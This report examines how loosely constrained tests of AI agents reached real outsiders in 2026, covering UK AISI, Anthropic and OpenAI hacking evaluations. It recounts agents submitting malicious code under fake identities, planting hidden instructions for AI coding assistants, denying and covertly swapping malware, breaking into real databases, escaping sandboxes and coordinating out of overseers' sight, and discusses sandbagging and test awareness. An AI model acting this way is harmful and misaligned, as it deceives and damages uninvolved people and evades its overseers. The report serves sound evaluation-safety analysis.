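# Unconstrained and controlled testing of AI agents, and the harm to third parties

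## What does it mean to test an AI agent without constraints?

In an unconstrained test, an AI agent can affect the real world and the people running the test place few limits on what it does. In a controlled test, the agent's effects should stay inside an environment the evaluator owns, or among people who have agreed to take part. The difference is a matter of degree. The distinction drew wide attention in summer 2026, when the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines the most capable AI models, each disclosed that agents in hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations that were not involved in the tests.

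AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to be sealed. People cite both kinds of case when arguing about "unconstrained" testing, so it helps to first separate the word's different meanings.

### Agents and evaluations

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, connected to tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account, which it uses to pursue a goal over many steps. The model only takes in text and images and puts out text. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes how that text becomes action in the AI Village, a public experiment in which more than fifteen agents share a group chat and work on open-ended goals. The agent receives a prompt containing its own notes, a description of its situation and the latest events. It replies in a fixed format that picks one tool, for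 instance a click at certain coordinates. A server carries out the click, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt, and the loop starts again.

The agent can act on the world only through that server, so whoever runs it has considerable control over what the agent can affect. Evaluators usually use this control to run the agent's actions in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them from reaching other systems. In Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, the program that exchanges messages with the model runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

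An evaluation adds a task, an environment to do it in, a choice of tools and a way of scoring the result. Most of the tests discussed here are hacking exercises. In a capture-the-flag task, as Anthropic (2026) describes it, the evaluator makes up a story, hides a secret (the "flag") on a target computer and asks the agent to retrieve it. A cyber range is a larger version that simulates a real computer network. Both are fairly easy to score, because the evaluator only has to check whether the agent retrieved the flag.

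A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Evaluators repeat runs because the same agent may succeed on one and fail on the next. On its harder capture-the-flag tasks, UK AISI averages five runs, each with a budget of up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Averaged this way, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Runs can also be long, which leaves a lot of activity to monitor. Those in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

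Some tests have no predefined success condition, such as a flag to find. *My pitch for the AI Village* calls the Village a "qualitative benchmark" whose main product is a record of what agents did when nobody broke the problem down for them. People have to read that record and judge it for themselves.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators may want to know an agent's capabilities or its propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents (2026)* defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. For example, a model that could teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so has the capability without the propensity.

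Much of the difficulty in capability testing comes from trying to measure what an agent could do if it tried, when a test shows only what it did. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. A successful run is good evidence of competence, but a failed run is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the agent may have lacked a tool, run out of budget or declined to do the task. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the best performance a model can give, so that they don't underestimate its capabilities. This is called capability elicitation, and loosening the limits on the agent is one way to do it.

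Measuring a propensity differs from measuring a capability because more capability lets an agent solve harder tasks, whereas a tendency like risk aversion can be too weak or too strong. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement (2026)* therefore uses a scale from −3 to +3 and scores responses against intervals with both a lower and an upper bound. The tendency an agent shows in actual use is the one that matters for safety, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* includes "under deployment conditions" in its definition of propensity. An organisation that does not know what those conditions will be has to rely more on capability results.

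Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put seven models into simulated continuations of an attack that an agent had attempted in AISI's July test. Six of the seven frequently continued the attack in situations where the same model, when asked directly, said that continuing would harm real people. If this holds more widely, a propensity test has to let the agent act, in surroundings realistic enough that it does not behave well merely because it has recognised a test.

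AISI ran the July test to measure hacking capability, but it also got evidence about propensity, because the agents had room to take out-of-scope actions. These are actions that the operators of a test neither request nor mean to allow, and they are how a test of hacking skill causes problems for third parties.

### Four settings

An evaluator can loosen the constraints on an agent by expanding what it can reach, turning off safeguards, forbidding less in its instructions, or letting it act without being watched or needing approval.

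Reach depends mostly on how the evaluator builds the sandbox. UK AISI divides isolation into tooling (which tools the agent has and whether it can run code), host (whether it can break out into the machine that runs the sandbox) and network (which outside systems, including the internet, it can contact). An evaluator can restrict one of these and leave another open. Network access can also be partial, such as access to only a few approved services.

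Safeguards are filters and refusals that a developer adds to a model to prevent misuse. A cyber classifier, for example, is a filter that blocks dangerous hacking activity. Trusted testers can often have such filters turned off, but this doesn't remove everything the developer taught the model. The models in AISI's July test had been trained on their developers' written principles, and AISI stressed in its technical report that they "were not helpful-only variants", meaning versions trained to comply without the usual refusals (quoted in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI gave this as part of the reason it had not seen a need for more explicit rules.

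Instructions can limit which systems an agent may attack and how it may behave, for example by forbidding it to deceive real people. An evaluator may set one kind of limit and forget the other, or set neither and assume that the limits are obvious. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Inside AI Policy that the agents in AISI's test had clearly gone beyond their assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions".

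Oversight includes both watching an agent and approving its actions. A person or an automated monitor can follow a run live and stop it, or somebody can read the transcript afterwards, which may be too late to prevent harm to third parties. Anthropic learned of one break-in from January 2026 only in August, when it was assembling transcripts for an outside review. Approval is stricter because the agent has to wait for permission before it takes certain steps.

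Evaluators can loosen each of these constraints separately. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 scenarios to see whether eight models, given a hacking challenge, would attack people unrelated to it. They switched off the cyber classifiers and simulated the entire environment so that no attack could harm a real person. AISI took a similar approach with an OpenAI model in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks (2026)* (a supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install). The agents' instructions described one target as in scope, and the researchers counted how often the agents went after something else. Both tests ran without safeguards but tightly controlled the agents' reach.

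The absence of safeguards alone is therefore not a reason to think that a test endangered anyone. The danger comes from a combination of conditions. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents (2026)* points out that a capability evaluation can give an agent an open-ended objective, tools for running code, a way to search and realistic materials all at once.

### Three tests on the four settings

AISI's cyber range of July 2026 was loosely constrained in all four respects, but not completely unconstrained in any. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the agents were deliberately given internet access, the cyber classifiers were off, and the runs had no monitoring built for the evaluation, although a sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but gave the agents no rules about how to use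 the internet.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs sealed capture-the-flag exercises that are meant to have no network access. Cyber safeguards are also off during these exercises, and in the four cases Anthropic investigated, the prompts did not state which systems were in scope. The lack of network access is supposed to make this harmless, so protection for outsiders depends almost entirely on the network being configured correctly.

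The AI Village has the widest reach of the three. Each agent has its own computer, an email account and internet access, and the organisers intervene rarely, typically with one to four steering messages a week. But the models are the same ones the public uses in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and an agent that wants to contact a real person must first ask the organisers for approval.

The approval rule came after the experiment. Binksmith writes that the organisers introduced it after noticing that agents often overestimated how much their messages would be worth to recipients, or did not consider this at all. The agents kept their email and internet access, so the organisers tightened only one setting. The case also shows that the settings depend on each other. Binksmith says the organisers tell the agents to use a request tool and not to go ahead if the answer is no. If that is the whole mechanism,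 the oversight works only as long as the agents follow their instructions.

Instructions in the Village have mostly served another purpose. In one week the organisers let every agent choose its own goal, with two provisos in the opening message, which the project's host, AI Digest, published. The agents were to produce no more documents and spreadsheets, and no more reports of supposed software bugs. Both provisos concerned tedious output, and the message also included a reminder that "there's a whole Internet out there".

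### How a test reaches outsiders

A third party, or outsider, is a person or organisation that a test affects but that neither runs the test nor has agreed to take part. Järviniemi and colleagues describe nearly the same group as "real people not involved in the evaluation". If an agent submits malicious code to a free software project, the volunteer who maintains the project is a third party, and so is GitHub, which hosts it. AISI's staff and the company that supplied the model are not third parties.

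Some cases are less clear. Twenty-three people chose to attend an event in San Francisco that the AI Village agents had organised, but whether they had agreed to be part of an experiment depends on what they knew about it. As a practical rule, the Village's agents need no approval to answer somebody who wrote to them first.

People can also be affected without being harmed. UK AISI found no evidence that its July test caused real-world harm, but real people received an agent's messages and a maintainer had to reject the agent's code.

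An agent can reach outsiders in four ways. Sometimes the evaluator deliberately gives it internet access, as AISI did so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a capable human attacker. AISI did not authorise attacks on anything outside the range, but no technical barrier prevented them. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the absence of any network sandboxing the most surprising thing in the technical report.

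Access can also stay open by mistake. Anthropic's agents had instructions saying they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. OpenAI reports the same kind of error at Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for it. In one of Irregular's exercises, the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. Accidental access is in one respect worse than deliberate access, because an evaluator who knowingly opens the internet can plan for it. Here the people in charge believed there was nothing to plan for, and the agents had false information about their environment.

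An agent can also gain access despite restrictions. In the OpenAI case that *AI Safety (2026)* recounts, agents in an isolated environment exploited a previously unknown flaw in one of its services, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluator had tried to isolate the agents, but the containment was too weak. The line between this and access that the evaluator grants deliberately is not always sharp in practice. AISI's agents did not need to escape anything, but one of them used an anonymity network to get round some of GitHub's restrictions.

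In the last way, the task itself involves outsiders, so no error or break-in is needed. The AI Village's first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible, which requires donors. A later goal was to hold an event in person, which requires guests. An evaluator could in principle run the hacking tests without an internet connection, but a fundraising test without one would need simulated donors or people who had agreed to play the part. It would then no longer measure how real strangers respond.

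## Why do evaluators loosen the constraints, and what does this reveal?

A fundraising test needs real strangers, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities such as hacking loosen the constraints because a restricted test can make a dangerous model look safe.

Developers and governments use test results to decide whether a model is ready for release and what protections it needs. A failed run is only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, so a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Yet Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that these decisions often assume that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. They add that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best performance, so evaluators do not know how much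 their results understate its abilities.

### The arithmetic of an underestimate

Suppose a developer has decided to add extra protections to a model if an agent built on it can break into a certain kind of network in at least 20% of attempts. The agent would succeed 30% of the time with a full set of tools, but it succeeds only 5% of the time in the evaluator's sandbox, which lacks some of them. The test gives a false negative, meaning that it misses a capability the agent has. The model passes, and the developer releases it without the protections it would have added had it known the true figure.

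Repeating the restricted test would not fix the problem, because the error comes from the set-up and not from chance. A thousand runs would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.05 and k = 20, this is about 64%.

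| Attempts | Restricted tools (5% per attempt) | Full tools (30% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.9% |

Even the restricted agent crosses the 20% threshold if it has five attempts. A threshold therefore means little unless the developer also specifies the number of attempts.

The formula can overstate the danger, because attempts at the same task are often not independent. If an agent always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen, its 5% success rate will not rise with twenty attempts at each task. Real agents seem to fall between this case and full independence. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in which government bodies from several countries tried out methods for testing agents, two open models attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model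 solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so for 57%. An evaluator who gave these models one attempt per task would have missed many tasks that they could do. The formula also ignores the possibility that each failed attempt on a real target may alert the defender.

### How much does elicitation change a score?

Barnett and Thiergart's main example, from 2024, is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. The model at first exploited 5% of the flaws in one common class, buffer overflows. A project called Naptime then gave the model new scaffolding, which is the software and instructions that turn a model into an agent. Its success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several.

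That is one dramatic case, and an old one for this field. *ClawsBench* (2026) is more systematic. It tested agents on office work in simulated workspaces, with and without scaffolding that explained what they had to work with. Scaffolding raised the success rate in all 11 combinations of model and harness (the program that runs the agent). With full scaffolding, the top five models completed between 53% and 63% of the tasks. Without it, GPT-5.4 completed 30% in the Codex harness, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17% in Claude Code. The spread of ten percentage points among the top five models was much smaller than the effect of the scaffolding. Between 39% and 65% of the runs without scaffolding ended within three steps, so much of the shortfall came from agents that never got started.

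Restrictions don't always matter this much. In the joint exercise, the evaluators removed one of the agents' two main tools, either the one for running system commands or the one for running Python. In a separate variation, they doubled the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. Removing a tool lowered the raw scores somewhat, but Seah and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, partly because the agents often reached the missing functions through the tool they still had. The larger budget hardly helped either. One model used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of tasks, but it was mostly repeating itself, and doubling its budget made almost no difference.

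So how much loosening a constraint helps depends on what the agent lacks. Telling an agent what its tools are helps a lot if it doesn't already know, but giving a stuck agent more time helps little. These two models also solved only about a tenth of the harder tasks, and stronger models may make better use of a large budget.

None of this yet gives an evaluator a reason to connect an agent to the internet. The gain in *ClawsBench* came entirely in simulated workspaces. The closest thing to direct evidence is a by-product of the joint exercise, in which Seah and colleagues had a language model scan the transcripts for obstacles. The model flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few of the easy ones. The agents may have needed something online to solve the hard tasks, or they may have been stuck and trying anything. The exercise did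 not vary internet access, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. That would require running the same agents on the same tasks with and without a connection.

### Filters off, internet on

UK AISI ran its July 2026 test with the cyber classifiers off and the internet open, and described this configuration as common practice when evaluating the most capable models. The case for switching off the classifiers is much stronger than the case for opening the internet.

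If a classifier blocks an agent at the first step of an attack, evaluators can't see what the agent could have done next. This matters because users find ways around classifiers, and a thief who stole the model could run it without them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing can give assurance about misuse only if evaluators are better at drawing out capabilities than attackers are. Access to versions of a model without safety training can give evaluators that advantage. If they can't get such a version to do something dangerous, an attacker with worse access probably can't either. That inference fails if the attacker can obtain the same version, and it is weak for attackers with the resources of a state, whose skill evaluators can hardly judge.

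A test without filters overstates what an ordinary customer can do with the product, and AISI acknowledged that its configurations did not reflect how developers offer the models to the public. But evaluators need to know what the filters block, and they can test the filters separately.

Outside evaluators are at a disadvantage to the developer because they see only what the developer lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that this leads to false negatives. If evaluators can use only the public product, its guardrails can hide how capable the model is, and its usage limits may prevent enough runs for a statistically meaningful result. Evaluators who can query a version without refusals, or read the model's written reasoning, have a better chance of telling refusal from inability.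 Those who can also inspect or retrain the model can find things that questioning alone would not reveal. Evaluators also need enough time, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Longer access would also help evaluators avoid overestimating a danger, because they could check surprising results.

Deeper access creates security risks. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or information about how to get past the filters, and a malicious evaluator could use an unrestricted model for a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal precautions can probably keep these risks manageable. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report for the London think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) also conclude that evaluators need enough access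 for a meaningful assessment. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to provide model versions without safety measures where appropriate.

However, all of this concerns evaluators' access to the model. An evaluator can study the unfiltered model and its internal workings for several months and still run every agent on a sealed network.

AISI's argument for open internet access, that a capable human attacker would have it, is less convincing. The comparison is reasonable because attackers do download tools and read documentation, but an evaluator can supply much of this through a list of approved sites. UK AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and will now require staff to justify internet access. It also admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not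 revisit that judgment quickly enough. Open access therefore looks more like a default that AISI kept after the reasons for it no longer held than something it had carefully decided elicitation required.

A defender of open access could reply that nobody can list an unexpected resource among approved sites in advance, and that a search for the upper limit should allow for such resources. That is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how much a restricted test would miss. Only the comparison described above, with and without a connection, could measure that.

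### Live websites and simulated ones

Another argument for loosening the constraints is realism. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks can either overstate or understate progress. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a model may learn the test without learning the skill. An agent may also fail for incidental reasons, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or a limit on how often it can contact a service. Benchmarks become less useful for measuring improvement as models near the maximum score, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

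Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with a few long, messy, real-world tasks and having people read the transcripts closely. For their first test, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The test cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on development and submission, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. People had to step in five times, but only once because the agent had made a mistake, losing track of some login details.

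A simulation could have tested most of these steps, but it could not have shown that Apple's real reviewers would approve the app despite defects such as a sound switch that did nothing. This result let the researchers warn Apple, four weeks before going public, that agents might soon submit apps in bulk. To me, the best argument for open tests seems to be that they can give institutions some notice of what agents are about to do to them.

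An ambitious test does not have to be open. Kapoor and colleagues treat openness as only one of five dimensions, alongside the length of the task, the number of tasks, human help and close reading of the transcripts. They count Anthropic's experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000 as an open-world evaluation, even though it ran in a sandbox. An agent's best performance depends in large part on money, time and someone to remove incidental obstacles.

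*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from *ClawsBench*, tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, such as making a purchase, booking an appointment or applying for a job. A program blocked the final request in each task so that no order or application went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1% and GLM-5 with 24.2%. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sixty-eight tasks were not solved by any model.

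These scores are far below those reported for the same agents on established simulated benchmarks such as WebArena and OSWorld. But the tasks differ too, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the websites being live. *WAREX* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the environment. It keeps the tasks of existing benchmarks and inserts a layer between the agent and the website that introduces common web failures, content changes and attacks. Agents that had done well under the default settings did much worse, and harder tasks cannot explain the drop.

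Both results suggest that a clean simulation overstates an agent's skill. That is a good reason to want a live test when deciding whether to let an agent book your travel. It is a weaker reason when the worry is dangerous capabilities, because overstating an agent's skill leads to too much protection rather than too little.

Realism and elicitation partly conflict because evaluators should remove ordinary obstacles to find the upper limit of a capability, but keep them to predict how an agent will perform in use. In *ClawBench*, anti-bot defences stopped some agents, others refused harmless requests, and many reached the last step but did not take it. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 tool calls per task and quit early in 85 of its 153 runs. Its 6.5% score reflects how it behaved in that harness, but is weak evidence of what it could have done with better elicitation, so a live test can also produce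 a false negative.

### Models that suspect a test

The case for realism is stronger when evaluators test propensities, since a model may behave well only because it believes it is being tested. Researchers call this belief evaluation awareness, whether or not it is correct.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and evaluators cannot always tell from the models' written reasoning. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic used tools that interpret a model's internal activity and found that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its behavioural testing without writing this down. Mythos Preview also appeared to be more aware of tests than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model Anthropic then offered to the public.

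The 29% figure makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, although it doesn't measure how often the model changed its behaviour, and its accuracy depends on the tools used to produce it. Real websites and real people should give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test than a mocked-up office does.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that evaluation awareness mainly threatens tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In a capability test, an agent that succeeds has the capability whether or not it knew it was being tested. This argument holds for successes but not for failures, because a model that suspects it is being tested for dangerous capabilities might deliberately do badly. Barnett and Thiergart raise this possibility, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model in the invented example were sandbagging, that would partly explain the measured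 5%, and better tools would not necessarily raise it.

The effect can also occur in a real setting. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, partly because they thought hiding it from capable models was becoming infeasible. They also told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it. The agent asked for help with the login details, but when it reached the phone number field in Apple's form, it made up a number. The researchers discovered this only when they read the logs, and they think their framing may have encouraged it.

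Conversely, an agent can act on the real internet and doubt that any of it is real. UK AISI could not establish when the agents in its July test understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario, and described its evidence as mixed. Such doubt is bad for outsiders, because an agent that thinks they are fictional may treat them as if they were. It also makes the test harder to interpret. If an agent deceives a real person whom it believes to be fictional, it is unclear whether the agent tends to deceive people or to play along with a story. Giving an agent access to the real internet does not settle this, and the evaluator still has to find out what the agent believed.

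### What an open setting costs as evidence

Open tests also have several scientific disadvantages compared with controlled ones. The most obvious is that nobody can repeat them exactly. Zhang and colleagues note that live websites change their layouts, run experiments on their visitors and vary by region or account. They recorded each run in detail so that others could check the verdicts, but they do not promise that the runs can be reproduced. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that the data behind a task can change, so that the evaluator's reference answer is no longer correct. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether the scores reported on one widely used live benchmark are stable from run to run.

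This makes comparisons over time difficult. If next year's model scores higher on the same live task, the model may be better, the website may have become easier to use, or somebody may have posted the answer. Comparisons between models are not much more reliable, because open tests are expensive and evaluators run them only a few times. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents. They recommend that evaluators who can afford it report success per dollar or over many attempts alongside the best result. When evaluators can't, a single success leaves the agent's true success rate very uncertain, because even an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time can succeed on its first attempt.

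An agent with internet access can also search for help during a hacking test. If it reads published research about a flaw, the test still measures a capability worth knowing about, because a real attacker would read that research too. But if it finds a solution to the exercise itself, the test overstates what the agent could do to a real target, for which no such solution exists. Evaluators have to read the transcripts to tell which happened, and these can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even automated analysis may miss things.

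It is also hard to turn a striking episode into a rate. In AISI's July test, agents took out-of-scope actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The usual 95% interval, roughly 5% to 14%, would apply only if the runs were independent samples of one set-up. But they involved seven models and two ranges, some had a faulty prompt, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. The 8% therefore describes that week's runs and does not estimate how often such agents will do this again. AISI says that it cannot yet give an estimate for other contexts.

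Evaluators can avoid the last of these problems in a simulation, because they can reset it to the same state before each run. They can also change one condition at a time. When AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, this control let it count how often an agent went after targets outside its scope.

### Does a discovery justify the test that produced it?

UK AISI's July test was designed to measure hacking skill, but the agents also attacked real targets. AISI called their conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". Willison, by contrast, wrote that such attacks were "entirely unsurprising" to him with an open connection and the classifiers off.

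Neither view does much to justify the practice. If Willison is right, AISI could have foreseen the behaviour and contained it. If, as AISI says, it did not anticipate the extent and severity, then the chance of finding this cannot have been one of its reasons for accepting the risk.

Exploratory research arguably always looks like this. Kapoor and colleagues value open tests partly because they bring out behaviour that nobody thought to test for, and an evaluator can sensibly expect surprises without knowing which ones. I find this partly persuasive, but an evaluator who expects surprises will set up the test to notice them early. Kapoor and colleagues recommend an automated monitor that flags anomalies during a run. AISI had not built one for its evaluation, and learned of the problem when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving its systems.

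Some luck was also involved. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A practice should be judged by what an evaluator could reasonably have expected from it beforehand, including the possibility that the maintainer in July 2026 would have been busy and approved the code.

The finding is valuable however it came about, because it gave evaluators a specific behaviour to look for. Researchers soon reproduced similar behaviour in simulations that put no outsider at risk, so a controlled test could have found it if somebody had thought to build one. It is hard to know whether anyone would have without the live episode, although Willison's lack of surprise suggests that people were close to thinking of it.

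## What happened when agents in hacking tests acted on the real internet?

Between January and July 2026, agents in hacking tests run by or for UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI attacked people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Most of the agents' attempts in AISI's test failed. In the Anthropic and OpenAI tests, agents broke into real companies and took data.

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the organisations that ran the tests, which have published a good deal but have reputations to protect. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* uses the companies' accounts to plan further research but does not treat them as "settled causal evidence". The accounts have changed over the months, and later versions have usually looked worse for the organisation than the first. But the three organisations agree that the agents were trying to solve the exercises they had been set.

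### UK AISI's cyber ranges

UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access. It later counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

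Most of the 19 actions were part of one incident. An agent running on Mythos 5 searched GitHub for projects whose themes matched its exercise and found one that it seems to have mistaken for part of the range. It then submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) containing malicious code. If the maintainer had accepted the change, anyone who later installed the software could have installed the malicious code with it.

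The agent created several fake identities to get the change accepted. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it emailed both project maintainers under invented names and used a second GitHub account to pose as an independent reviewer. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages. A human maintainer saw the malicious code and rejected it.

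When a GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent then swapped the malicious code for a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. The agent waited a few minutes before backing up the denial from its second account, so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. The episode lasted about a day and a half.

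One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to cooperate with agents working on the same exercise and explained how to reuse its accounts, which later agents did. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories and 33 software releases on GitHub in a separate run.

UK AISI's first report described the targets, somewhat cautiously, as "in practice" real people. In its follow-up investigation, published on 23 October, Järviniemi and colleagues state plainly that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation.

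AISI says that its investigation "has not identified any resulting real-world harm", though it also says that some actions had "a limited real-world effect" and leaves the details to the technical report. In the clearest case, a GitHub user was suspicious of something the agent had posted and ran its code in an isolated container to see what the code did. Chaos Labs recounts that Mythos 5 briefly had full control inside that container. It looked around, tried to make its access permanent and watched for GitHub credentials. It recovered nothing, and AISI found no evidence that it got any further.

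The two statements are compatible if "harm" means stolen data or damaged systems, but harder to reconcile if it has a broader meaning. A hostile agent controlled a stranger's container, a maintainer had to deal with a campaign of deception, and GitHub had to help clean up activity that broke its terms of service. The user also avoided harm because they had taken a precaution that AISI had not. If they had run the code on an ordinary computer with their GitHub credentials on it, they might have been harmed even in the narrower sense.

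### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its old test transcripts for anything similar. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations, out of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. All six runs involved environments built by the testing firm Irregular, and the agents' prompts stated that there was no internet access. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

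Four of the six runs attacked the same company. Irregular had invented a target business whose name matched a real website. When the agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, had trouble reaching the simulated target, they found and attacked the real company. They took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In its September assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report had called this incident the most serious of the three but not mentioned any deletion.

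In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the computers of another invented company to install it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them was a scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malware. The agent had not known that this company existed, but it used credentials that its code sent back from the scanner to get into the company's database.

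Anthropic counts only the security company as breached in this incident, although the code also ran on 14 other systems. The figure of "three organisations" therefore covers only the break-ins that the agents followed up. More than three outsiders ran code that an agent had written to attack them.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the system as real. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged by this at first, but when it later re-ran the model from points in the transcript, the model usually continued. Anthropic now thinks the stop may have been luck.

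In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across transcripts that the July search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". This makes it less likely that there was a fifth break-in of the same kind, but it doesn't show how many milder cases there were.

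Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a company's production database. The firm says its staff had checked the invented company name against real businesses and websites but missed a little-known domain. In a handful of runs, models from several of Irregular's customers attacked that domain. It also says that all the disclosures after 30 July refer to this same issue.

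That account fits the four Opus 4.7 runs and the OpenAI case at Irregular in which a fictional target shared its name with a real site. It doesn't fit the rest of what Anthropic reports, which says that its first three incidents each arose in a different scenario. All three involved the open connection, but only one depended on the coincidence of names, so a more careful check of company names would have prevented only that one.

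Anthropic seems to accept this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Nobody had checked before the runs that the environment was closed, and there was no monitor that could have stopped a run.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test was also meant to be closed. The agents worked on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. Their sandboxes let them install approved software packages through an internal service, while other controls were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that ship with its products. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release.

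According to OpenAI, the first trouble came in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package service. This grew into an improvised message board. On 26 May, agents in another piece of research got onto the internet, found six publicly exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users, and used them to create a repository on the site. At about the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the May repository to the July attack, which came about six weeks later.

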